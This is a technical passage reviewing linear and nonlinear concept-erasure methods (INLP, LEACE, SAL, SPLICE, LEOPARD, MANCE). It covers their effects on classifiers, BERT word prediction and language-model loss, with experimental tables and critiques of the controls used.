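On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. On the contradiction task, INLP reduced the classifier to chance accuracy at every level except the one where task and concept were unrelated. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions. Because the classifiers were frozen, these drops come partly from a mismatch between the classifiers and the edited vectors, as well as from lost information.

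Stopping INLP early can make a classifier depend more on the concept being erased. One common rule ends INLP when main-task accuracy starts to drop. On the artificial data with 80% agreement, this happened in about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure, which is the mixing that the proof predicts.

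These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing with INLP, which treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that a model uses the erased concept. Accuracy fell here even though the classifiers had never used the concept. A control that erases random directions may not detect this error, because random directions have no particular connection to the task, whereas a concept probe can select exactly the directions that matter to the task.

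The criticism depends partly on the definition of success. Kumar and colleagues want the eraser to leave task features alone even if these still predict the concept. If a task label agrees with the concept in 80% of cases, preserving it perfectly lets a classifier predict the concept with 80% accuracy. This violates linear guardedness when both labels are balanced, so any method that aims for linear guardedness must alter the task features. That goal accounts for part of the reported failure, but it doesn't explain the result on artificial data with unrelated labels, where INLP still reduced task accuracy to 50%.

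The same ambiguity affects adversarial training, which Zhao and Gordon used on the census data. On the contradiction data, the concept probe's accuracy stopped falling when it roughly matched how often the two labels agree. A representation with only task features would give that result, but so could one that still contained the concept. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes has similar problems. Mean projection and LEACE calculate their directions from averages and covariances, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to them.

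### Random and chosen directions in BERT

A 2025 experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lets us compare the number of directions removed with the damage. They used INLP, mean projection and LEACE to erase each of three grammatical properties from BERT's vectors: dependency labels (41 classes), fine-grained parts of speech (45) and coarse parts of speech (12). The training set had 39,832 sentences and the test set had 1,700. They trained new probes to check the erasure, and ran the random-erasure control and the gold-label test.

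All three methods erased the properties about equally well. The new probes were at most 3.5 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, and some were less accurate. Word-prediction accuracy, in contrast, varied widely. The table gives the number of projections in brackets:

| Edit | Dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
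| INLP | 8.74% (779) | 14.6% (765) | 72.95% (240) |
| random control for INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| mean projection | 79.49% (41) | 65.39% (45) | 86.87% (12) |
| random control for mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% (41) | 70.96% (45) | 90.18% (12) |
| random control for LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

The random controls show how much damage comes from the number of directions alone. Removing 12 random directions lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and removing 41 or 45 lowered it by at most 0.4. Removing 240, nearly a third of the 768, lowered it by only 3.9 points, but removing 765 left almost no accuracy. A random projection probably shrinks the scores of all candidate words by roughly the same factor and adds some noise, so the right word usually keeps the highest score until few dimensions remain.

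INLP failed the random control for dependencies and fine parts of speech, where removing random directions did more harm than removing the concept directions. This is partly because the two edits differed in rank. INLP's 779 projections outnumber BERT's 768 dimensions, but they overlapped so heavily that the measured rank of the representations fell from 739 only to 110 for dependencies and to 122 for fine parts of speech. Random directions almost never overlap this way, so removing 765 of them leaves three dimensions and removing 779 leaves none.

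The cosine similarities support this explanation. After k random directions are removed, the expected cosine between the old and new vectors is about √(1 − k/768). This gives 0.83 for 240 directions and 0.06 for 765, close to the measured values of 0.83 and 0.05. For 779 directions, the measured value is −0.04. An orthogonal projection can't produce a negative cosine, so this is probably rounding error in vectors that were essentially zero. With nothing left to distinguish positions, the model must predict the same word everywhere, and 4.67% is probably how often that word is correct.

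The control was therefore harsher than the edit it was supposed to match. A fairer control would have removed about as many independent directions as INLP did, and INLP might have passed it. INLP passed the control for all three properties in the original *Amnesic Probing* experiment. For fine parts of speech, accuracy was 12.31% after INLP and 56.47% after the random control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference between the original results and theirs mainly to INLP's random starting weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. Their numbers of projections correspond to 19 rounds for dependencies, 17 for fine parts of speech and 20 for coarse ones. If the starting weights can change whether INLP passes the control, INLP is a poor basis for claims about what BERT uses.

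INLP passed the control on coarse parts of speech, but the result also suggests that INLP did unnecessary damage. It lowered accuracy by 21 points, while mean projection lowered it by 7 and removing the 240 random directions lowered it by 4. Even if those two losses added up, they would account for only 11 of INLP's 21 points. Some of INLP's extra directions were probably more useful to BERT than random ones, as the argument about task features predicts.

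For gender in word vectors, by contrast, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that the last 27 of INLP's 35 rounds had about the same effect as random projections. Different tests could explain the disagreement. They measured word similarity and gender associations, whereas the BERT test measured word prediction, which is closely tied to part of speech.

The gold-label test produced these accuracies:

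| Erasure method | Dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% |
| mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% |
| LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% |

After INLP, accuracy stayed about 10 points below the mean-projection result for dependencies and 5 points below it for fine parts of speech. INLP had lowered the rank by more than 600 in both cases. For coarse parts of speech, INLP lowered the rank by 198, and accuracy was only 0.2 points below the mean-projection result. Removing the excess directions thus removed information that the labels could not replace.

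The recovery from 8.74% to 87.06% on dependencies is large for vectors with a measured rank of about 110. Much of the original drop must have come from the erased labels or from a mismatch between the edited vectors and the frozen output layer. The task is also relatively easy, since the input includes the word that BERT must predict. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues hid that word, INLP failed the random control on the same two properties, and the other methods again passed on all three. Their published figures come from one run, but they report similar results in others.

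### When a projection must erase nonlinear information

The limit of k − 1 directions applies only to removing differences between class averages. To prevent nonlinear classifiers from detecting the concept, an eraser must also remove differences in how the classes spread around their averages, and a projection can do this only by discarding directions.

Let D be the difference between the covariance matrices of two classes. A projection equalizes the covariances only if D is zero when restricted to the space that remains. If D has p positive and n negative eigenvalues and none equal to zero, the largest such space has min(p, n) dimensions, so the projection must remove at least half of the dimensions. For example, suppose women's vectors have variances of 1 and 4 in two uncorrelated coordinates, and men's have 4 and 1. The diagonal direction has a variance of 2.5 in both groups, so a projection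 can keep it. If men's vectors varied more in every direction, a projection would have to remove every dimension to equalize the covariances.

Real erasers settle for approximate equality, so the practical cost has to come from experiments. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection onto a chosen number r of dimensions. Training adjusts a matrix U with r columns to minimize

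γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²,

where the first term keeps the columns at right angles and of length one. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the projected classes differ. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each class and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs from different classes. With the similarity functions that LEOPARD uses, MMD is zero only if the classes have identical distributions. A final step replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

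A cascaded version of LEOPARD first removes the k − 1 directions needed for linear guardedness. This makes the class averages fully equal, which minimizing MMD alone often fails to do.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested many values of r on DIAL tweets with race as the concept and sentiment as the main task. Their version has 176,000 tweets and is balanced for both labels. Each tweet has a 300-dimensional vector from a DeepMoji network fine-tuned for sentiment. Nonlinear classifiers gave the following accuracies:

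| Dimensions kept | Race, standard | Sentiment, standard | Race, cascaded | Sentiment, cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (no edit) | 88.0% | 75.8% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| 200 | 84.8% | 75.2% | 83.1% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 78.9% | 74.4% | 77.4% | 74.4% |
| 75 | 75.8% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| 50 | 70.2% | 71.6% | 67.6% | 71.8% |
| 25 | 61.1% | 68.4% | 62.4% | 72.8% |
| 15 | 56.8% | 67.4% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

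The standard curve bends when around 75 dimensions remain. Removing the first 225 directions lowers sentiment accuracy by 2.0 points, and removing the next 60 lowers it by another 6.4. Most of the erasure also happens in those last 60 removals, since race accuracy falls by 12 points before the bend and by 19 after it. The bend is therefore much gentler when sentiment loss is measured relative to erasure. For each point of race accuracy removed, sentiment accuracy falls by about 0.16 points before the bend and 0.34 after it.

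The cascaded curve is less regular. Sentiment accuracy is 70.8% at 40 dimensions, rises to 72.8% at 25 and falls to 70.2% at 15. These changes are several times the reported variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points. But that variation probably reflects only retraining the classifiers, and each value of r also requires training a new projection, so small differences between neighboring ranks are unreliable.

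If race and sentiment are unrelated in this balanced dataset, correlation between them does not make any of the loss unavoidable. FaRM and KRaM, two erasers that are not restricted to projections, also did better. Both lowered race accuracy to 53.7% and left sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that LEOPARD must discard many dimensions here because it uses a linear projection to remove information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

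### When rank predicts damage

Rank is most informative when the removed directions are random, because it then determines the expected share of variance removed. It is also useful for comparing successive edits by one method. Damage rarely grows linearly with rank, however, so an engineer needs to look for the bend in the curve. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest either setting a limit on leakage and keeping as many dimensions as the limit allows, or plotting leakage and task accuracy against r to find a plateau.

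Their results on the biographies show why rank is a poor guide when the methods differ. Always guessing the most common gender is right 53.5% of the time in their data:

| Method | Rank after the edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
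| LEOPARD, cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

FaRM's edited vectors still span 759 dimensions, yet profession accuracy falls by 24 points. LEOPARD keeps only 250 dimensions and loses 10 points with nearly the same leakage. FaRM and KRaM erase with neural networks, which can produce vectors that span many dimensions while destroying distinctions between examples. On the tweets, however, FaRM keeps 264 of 300 dimensions and loses only 2 points of sentiment accuracy, less than LEOPARD loses when it erases race almost as fully.

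LEOPARD also reaches a plateau on the biographies. Reducing the representations from 150 dimensions to 50 lowers gender accuracy by less than 2 points but profession accuracy by more than 11.

Among linear edits, damage depends heavily on which directions the method removes. In BERT, removing the 12 directions that mean projection selects for coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 7.3 points, almost twice the loss from removing 240 random directions. Methods that leave the same number of dimensions can also do different amounts of damage. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced GloVe's 300-dimensional word vectors to 50 dimensions, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.60 with cascaded LEOPARD and to 0.34 with the standard version.

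## Why erasers that remove the same directions do unequal damage

Two linear erasers can remove the same directions and still do unequal damage, because they can map the rest of each vector differently. Linear guardedness depends only on which directions an eraser removes. How it maps the rest doesn't change how much information survives, but it does change the input to a network's later layers.

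### Orthogonal and oblique projections

The directions that a projection sends to zero form its kernel, and its outputs form its range. In two dimensions, a projection slides every point parallel to the kernel line until it reaches the range line. The projection is orthogonal if the two lines meet at a right angle and oblique otherwise.

SAL and mean projection both use orthogonal projections, which researchers often chose because they take each point to the nearest point in a given range. *LEACE* points out that erasure fixes the kernel but not the range, so an oblique projection with the same kernel may move the points less.

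In a small example from the paper, the first coordinate X₁ and the concept Z are unrelated, and each is ±1 equally often. The second coordinate is their sum, X₁ + Z. Only the second coordinate covaries with the concept, so the orthogonal projection sets it to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with X₁, for a mean squared change of 1. A retrained classifier gains nothing from this copy, because X₁ is also in the first coordinate. But a frozen layer that reads only the second coordinate still receives X₁, the part of its usual input unrelated to the concept.

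### The LEACE formula

If the representations vary in every direction, their covariance matrix Σ has full rank and the LEACE edit is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ),

where μ is the average representation and W = Σ^(−1/2). The edit has three steps:

1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by W. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Project: multiply by Q, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector in the directions that covary with the concept.
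3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹ to return that part to the original scale, then subtract it from x.

The comparison with SAL is easiest for a concept coded as a single number. Let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the concept. Both methods subtract a multiple of c:

LEACE: x − c · [c · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c · Σ⁻¹c]

SAL: x − c · [c · x] / [c · c]

The numerator in the LEACE formula is the best linear estimate of the concept, relative to the concept's average, so LEACE moves each vector in proportion to how strongly it indicates the concept. SAL moves each vector in proportion to its position along c, which also reflects anything else that varies in that direction.

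LEACE minimizes the mean squared change by replacing each coordinate with the closest linear function of x that has no covariance with the concept. It solves for each coordinate separately, so giving some coordinates more weight than others doesn't change the solutions. The same edit therefore minimizes both the Euclidean and the Mahalanobis distance.

The edit can be even smaller if the engineer knows the concept label of every input. The paper derives a version of LEACE that uses the true label instead of the estimate. For a concept coded as a single number, this version's mean squared change equals that of ordinary LEACE multiplied by the share of the concept's variance that a linear model can explain.

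### Equal information for a refit classifier

When the covariance matrix is full rank and SAL removes every direction that covaries with the concept, LEACE and SAL have the same kernel, the span of those directions. Their outputs then contain the same information. LEACE changes a vector only by adding an element of the kernel, which SAL maps to zero, so applying SAL after LEACE gives the same result as applying SAL alone. Likewise, applying LEACE after SAL gives the same result as applying LEACE alone. Each output is therefore an invertible linear function of the other.

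A linear classifier can absorb that function into its weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that classifiers refit on the two outputs make identical predictions for every input. The proof assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training uses no regularization (a penalty on large weights). A neural network can absorb the function into its first layer, but training may not find equally good solutions on the two outputs.

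In the earlier two-variable example, the representation is x = (a, s), where a is the concept and s is the task label y plus noise, and c = (1, 0.6). LEACE subtracts a · c, which leaves (0, v) with v = s − 0.6a. Because a² is always 1, the mean squared change is 1² + 0.6² = 1.36. The orthogonal projection subtracts (a + 0.6s)/1.36 times c, which leaves (−0.44v, 0.74v). With a noise level of 0.5, its mean squared change is 2.17/1.36, or about 1.60. Both outputs are multiples of v, so the best refit accuracy is 83.0% for both.

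### Unequal effects on frozen layers

Holstege and colleagues identify two situations in which the range does affect predictions. One is refitting a classifier with regularization. In the example, the orthogonal projection's output is 0.86 times as long as LEACE's, so the classifier needs weights 17% larger to make the same predictions, and regularization penalizes larger weights more.

In the other situation, the classifier or network stays frozen. SPLICE is a third eraser designed for this case. It has the same kernel as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the representation and the main-task labels. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE makes the smallest mean squared change. It requires task labels, and no solution exists if a direction that covaries with the task lies inside the kernel. SPLICE and LEACE make the same edit only if the concept and task directions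 are at right angles after whitening.

In the two-variable example, SPLICE produces (0.94v, 1.56v). The table compares the three edits, using the best classifier for the original data and keeping it frozen:

| Edit | Mean squared change, noise 0.5 | Frozen accuracy, noise 0.5 | Mean squared change, noise 2 | Frozen accuracy, noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 1.36 | 83.0% | 1.36 | 62.1% |
| orthogonal projection | 1.60 | 83.0% | 2.59 | 37.9% |
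| SPLICE | 2.42 | 83.0% | 6.91 | 62.1% |

At a noise level of 0.5, the frozen classifier relies mainly on s, and the choice of range doesn't affect its accuracy. At a noise level of 2, s is a weak predictor, so the original classifier relies heavily on a and scores 81.4%. The orthogonal projection puts −0.44v in the coordinate that originally held a. The classifier still gives that coordinate a large weight, but the sign of the value is reversed, so accuracy falls below chance. Refitting the classifier would raise accuracy to 62.1%, the same as for the other two edits.

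The example is extreme because the erased direction is half of the space. But LEACE also did less harm than SAL in language models, where the later layers stay frozen. The table also shows that an edit can work well without making the smallest change. At a noise level of 2, the mean squared change is more than twice as large for SPLICE as for the orthogonal projection, yet the frozen classifier performs much better after SPLICE. Holstege and colleagues conjecture that task-relevant information lies in the directions that covary with the task labels, and report that SPLICE outperformed other erasers on the biographies.

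One disadvantage of oblique projections is that they can lengthen vectors, which orthogonal projections never do. In the noiseless version of the example, LEACE turns (1, −1), which has length 1.41, into (0, −1.6). In early experiments for *LEACE*, which applied the edit at every layer of a language model, vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed, a problem SAL never caused.

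The final procedure compares the total variance before and after the edit. If the variance would rise, the procedure uses a weighted average of the LEACE and SAL matrices that keeps the variance unchanged. Any such average still maps the concept's covariances to zero, so it preserves linear guardedness. With an exact covariance matrix, LEACE cannot raise the total variance, so this check presumably corrects for numerical errors.

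### Edits that leave the natural region

LEACE keeps the average change small, but it applies the same rule to every vector and does not guarantee that the result resembles a representation a real input would produce. A frozen layer was trained on representations of real inputs, so its response to other vectors is hard to predict.

Avitan and colleagues assume that natural representations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Their manifold constraint hypothesis is that, among edits that remove the target concept equally well, those that stay on this surface damage other concepts less.

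To check the assumption that natural representations are concentrated, the paper estimates how many dimensions the vectors occupy locally. The estimates were 34 to 53 for texts about sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) and 365 to 461 for the biographies. The vectors in the experiments have between 768 and 5,376 coordinates, so natural representations do seem to be concentrated, but much less so for the biographies. According to the paper, the benefit of its method should shrink as the number of local dimensions approaches the number of coordinates. However, the method helped most with gender in the biographies, while simpler methods had already removed most of the information about sycophancy. That result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it suggests that other factors contributed to the improvement.

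### How MANCE works

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) moves each vector in 60 small steps. It trains a neural probe for the concept and retrains it every eighth round, because each set of edits may leave information that the old probe doesn't use. In every round, it does the following for each vector:

1. Estimate the tangent space, the flat space that best approximates the manifold near the vector. MANCE finds the nearest natural representations and computes the directions in which they vary most. It keeps at least eight directions, and more if the estimated number of local dimensions is higher.
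2. Find the direction for the edit. MANCE computes the probe's gradient, the direction in which a small movement changes the probe's output fastest, and projects it onto the tangent space. It then gives more weight to directions in which the neighbors vary widely and rescales the result to a length of one, û.
3. Take a capped step, x − λ(x · û)û. MANCE chooses λ so that the vector moves by one tenth of its average distance to its neighbors, with an upper limit of 64 on λ.

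Suppose the natural vectors lie along a horizontal line, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the neighbors are 5 units away on average. An unrestricted step would move the vector mostly upward, away from the line. MANCE discards the vertical part of the gradient and moves the vector 0.5 units horizontally.

These steps keep a vector near the manifold only approximately. Because of the rescaling, MANCE takes a full-sized step even if almost none of the gradient lies in the tangent space. The cap also applies to each step separately, so the total movement can be much larger than the cap. The cap increases with the vector's average distance to its neighbors, so a vector that drifts away from them can take longer steps, and nothing in the procedure pulls it back.

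MANCE⁺⁺, the strongest version, first applies LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the covariances of the concept's two classes differ most. In one timing test, it took 475 seconds, compared with 24 for Obliviator and 4 for LEACE. Editing new inputs also requires searching for their neighbors among the original vectors.

### Leakage at fixed damage budgets

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings. The 39 text settings pair each of 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. Each concept has one control: answer preference for sycophancy, profession for gender and helpfulness for safety. The other 80 settings use photographs of faces.

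The table shows average leakage in the text settings, in percentage points, for four limits on the loss of control accuracy. The number in brackets is coverage, out of 39 settings. "Unconstrained" is a version of MANCE⁺⁺ that follows the full gradient instead of its projection.

| Method | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
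| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.7 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| unconstrained | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 10.0 (32) | 9.8 (33) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) | 1.8 (39) | 1.6 (39) |
| MANCE⁺⁺ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) | 0.0 (39) |

The largest gain was for gender. At the 5-point limit, MANCE⁺⁺ brought gender accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

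The paper's two main tables give different coverage for Obliviator. The table used for the numbers above gives 39 settings at every limit. The other gives 13 settings at the first three limits and 19 at the last, with no leakage in any of them. Avitan and colleagues use the lower counts to argue that Obliviator looks good only because it fails on the hard settings. Their appendix, which lists each setting separately, contradicts this. At the 1-point limit, it gives values for Obliviator in more than 20 settings, many with high leakage, such as 24.6 points for gender in Mistral-7B. The 13 is probably the number of settings in which Obliviator reached chance, which the first table also gives as 13.

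With the corrected counts, Obliviator covers more settings than MANCE⁺⁺ at the 1-point limit. If its six missing settings are counted as unedited, MANCE⁺⁺ has the lower average leakage only when the unedited vectors leak less than about 19 points on average. The two methods are also closer in individual settings than the averages suggest. For gender in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, leakage was 21.5 points with MANCE⁺⁺ and 13.5 with Obliviator. At the 3-point limit, MANCE⁺⁺ is clearly ahead. It is missing only two settings, and even 50 points of leakage in each would raise its average to 2.6.

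These numbers may understate the remaining leakage. The probe is a small neural network trained for at most 200 steps, and its accuracy often equals the majority baseline exactly, as it would if the probe always predicted the most common class. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, which is the baseline. A new probe scored 60.6% after two more directions were removed. Removing directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed gender information that was still present.

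This weakness affects comparisons with other experiments on the biographies. At the 5-point limit, MANCE⁺⁺ lost only 1.4 points of profession accuracy on average, while other nonlinear erasers lost 6 points or more in the tests by Simai and colleagues. MANCE⁺⁺ may erase gender with less damage, or a stronger set of probes might find more of the gender information it left.

### The test of the manifold constraint

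Applying MANCE after other erasers also reduced leakage. At the 1-point limit, average leakage fell from 19.1 to 1.5 points for LEACE and from 15.2 to 1.8 for INLP. But LEACE and INLP target only linear information, so any good nonlinear step might have reduced leakage by a similar amount.

The unconstrained version is a more direct test of the hypothesis. It uses the same preprocessing and the same type of probe as MANCE⁺⁺ but leaves far more leakage and exceeds the damage limits in more settings. Avitan and colleagues attribute these worse results to the missing manifold constraint, and they say in their appendix that the two methods differ only in the direction of their steps.

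However, the unconstrained version also lacks the cap on each vector's movement. It uses λ = 29.31 for every vector, the average value in MANCE⁺⁺. Vectors can still move different distances in the two versions, because distance also depends on the component x · û. MANCE⁺⁺ uses a large λ when this component is small and a small λ when it is large. With a fixed λ, the vectors with large components move farthest.

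A fixed value this large can also make the procedure unstable. One step multiplies the component of x along û by 1 − 29.31 = −28.31, which reverses its sign. A second step in the same direction would make the component about 800 times as large as the original. Successive directions may well be similar, because the same probe supplies the gradients for eight rounds. The cap in MANCE⁺⁺ prevents this growth.

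Some or all of the unconstrained version's extra damage may therefore come from steps that are too long. A fairer test would follow the full gradient but limit each vector's movement to one tenth of its average distance to its neighbors. Without that comparison, the results support MANCE⁺⁺ as a complete procedure but provide only weak evidence for the manifold hypothesis.

The experiments also didn't return the edited vectors to a frozen network, where staying near natural representations should matter most. Avitan and colleagues instead measured damage with control probes. They must have trained new probes at least for Obliviator, because its output can have a different number of dimensions from the original. Unlike frozen layers, retrained probes can adapt to unusual vectors.

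### Face attributes with related and unrelated controls

The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labeled attributes, and CLIP, a model that represents images and text, supplies the vectors. Avitan and colleagues erased each attribute in turn. The damage limits apply separately to the five least and the five most correlated controls. Each cell gives the number of attributes with an edit within the limit, followed by the number at chance:

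| Damage limit | MANCE⁺⁺, weakly correlated controls | Obliviator, weakly correlated controls | MANCE⁺⁺, strongly correlated controls | Obliviator, strongly correlated controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39, 35 | 15, 15 | 19, 15 | 2, 2 |
| 3 points | 40, 39 | 29, 29 | 34, 28 | 15, 15 |
| 5 points | 40, 40 | 39, 37 | 38, 33 | 30, 30 |
| 10 points | 40, 40 | 40, 38 | 40, 36 | 34, 34 |

MANCE⁺⁺ has a large advantage at the two tightest limits, especially when the controls correlate strongly with the target. At the 10-point limit, the methods are nearly equal. Many attributes are also easy to erase by this measure. INLP reaches chance on 26 of the 40 at every limit, probably because many attributes are rare and a probe can do little better than always guessing "absent". The other 14 attributes are more informative.

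One of them is "male", which MANCE⁺⁺ erases to chance within the 1-point limit when the controls are weakly correlated. When the controls are strongly correlated, no MANCE⁺⁺ edit meets that limit, and the best edit within a 3- or 5-point limit leaves 37.3 points of leakage, the same as LEACE.

Correlation can explain that failure without any fault in the method. The earlier estimate for "wearing lipstick" suggested that full independence from gender would lower a probe's accuracy from 90% to at most 60%. Even if the other four controls lost nothing, the average loss over the five would be at least 6 points, above the 5-point limit. If the edit that succeeded with weakly correlated controls really removed all the information about gender, it must also have removed much of the information about lipstick. The test didn't measure that loss because its controls were attributes such as narrow eyes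 and blurriness, which have almost no correlation with gender.

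## Language modeling loss after erasure

Erasing a concept inside a language model can do far more harm than the classifier results suggest, because the layers after the edit normally stay frozen. In the main experiment on this, from *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text.

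### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. A linearly guarded representation can still contain nonlinear traces of the concept, and the next nonlinear layer can turn them back into a form that a linear probe can detect. In the earlier noiseless example, linear erasure left a single number v from which a nonlinear probe could recover the concept perfectly, and a network layer could compute the same function as that probe.

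Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing:

1. Run labeled text through the model up to the input of the first layer, and fit LEACE to those vectors.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited vectors through the layer.
3. Fit a new edit to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue in this way to the last layer.

Fitting every edit on the unedited model would be simpler, but the edits can fail when applied together because each one changes the vectors that reach later layers.

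For example, suppose the concept a is +1 or −1 equally often, and the first layer receives two coordinates. The first equals a. The second is 2 or −2 with equal probability when a is +1, and 1 or −1 with equal probability when a is −1. The layer outputs the absolute value of the second coordinate minus half of the first. In the unedited model, the output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 when a is +1 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 when a is −1, so an eraser fitted to that output would change nothing. But erasing a from the layer's input sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged, because the second averages zero for both values of a. The output is then 2 when a is +1 and 1 when a is −1, so a linear probe can read the concept perfectly. Scrubbing fits the second eraser to these new outputs and removes the difference.

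Fitting the edits in order takes a single pass through the model if the experimenter stores every token's vectors between layers, which took up to 500 gigabytes in this experiment. Otherwise, the experimenter must rerun all the earlier layers for each new edit, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Erasing part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed three sizes of LLaMA, a model family from Meta, and four sizes of Pythia, a family from the research group EleutherAI. Both families predict each token from the text before it. The researchers tested Pythia on a held-out part of its training collection, the Pile, and LLaMA on RedPajama, a public reconstruction of its training data. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. Neither collection has grammatical labels, so they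 used the program spaCy to tag parts of speech automatically.

The table shows the language modeling loss, in bits per byte, after erasure with LEACE, SAL, and a random-erasure control of the same rank. SAL removes every direction that covaries with the labels. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
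|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions raised the loss by at most 0.09 bits per byte and had no visible effect on LLaMA. LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 to 2.93 bits per byte, and SAL raised it by 2.54 to 4.07.

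These differences are easier to picture as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. Perplexity equals 2 raised to the number of bits per token. If a token averages four bytes, LLaMA 7B's original 0.69 bits per byte is 2.76 bits per token, for a perplexity of about 7. After LEACE, the perplexity is 2^6.92, or about 121. After SAL, it is about 8,000, compared with about 3,100 when predicting from token frequencies alone.

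Three of the four Pythia models therefore performed worse after LEACE than a predictor that ignores the context, and all seven models did after SAL.

Among the LLaMA models, the damage from LEACE increased with size, from 1.04 to 1.18 to 1.34 bits per byte. Larger models may rely more on part of speech, but they also have more layers, so scrubbing edits them more times. The Pythia models show no steady trend. Their loss after LEACE was lowest at 1.4 billion parameters and highest at 6.9 billion.

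### True effect and collateral loss

Part of speech helps a model predict text, so even an edit that removed only part of speech would raise the loss, and some of the increase comes from losing the concept itself. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models they tested rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The random control supports that conclusion only weakly. It matched the number of directions that scrubbing removed at each layer but not their variance, which is usually much larger for concept directions than for random ones. It was also gentler across the network, because the experimenters removed the same random directions at every layer for each batch of text, while scrubbing fits a new set at each layer and so can disturb many more directions in total.

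SAL and LEACE both achieve linear guardedness, but SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits per byte, 1.51 more than LEACE did. At least 1.51 bits of SAL's increase were therefore unnecessary. Belrose and colleagues point out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. LEACE could also overestimate it, and the gap between the two methods doesn't show by how much.

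Besides the larger distortion from orthogonal projection, some of SAL's extra damage may come from the lack of a constant shift in the version used in this experiment. Without the shift, SAL set the components along the removed directions to zero instead of to their averages. If those averages were far from zero, this moved every vector by an additional fixed amount that erasure did not require.

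For the three Pythia models that did worse than token frequencies, we can calculate a minimum for LEACE's collateral loss. Missing information alone can't make a predictor worse than that baseline, because a predictor can use the frequencies without knowing anything about the context. Any loss above the baseline must come from frozen layers that respond badly to unfamiliar vectors and give too little probability to plausible tokens. That excess is 0.13 bits per byte for Pythia 160M, 0.54 for Pythia 12B and 0.91 for Pythia 6.9B, where it is almost a third of the total increase. The real share is probably larger, since the edited vectors are likely to contain a lot of information about the context that the frozen layers can't use.

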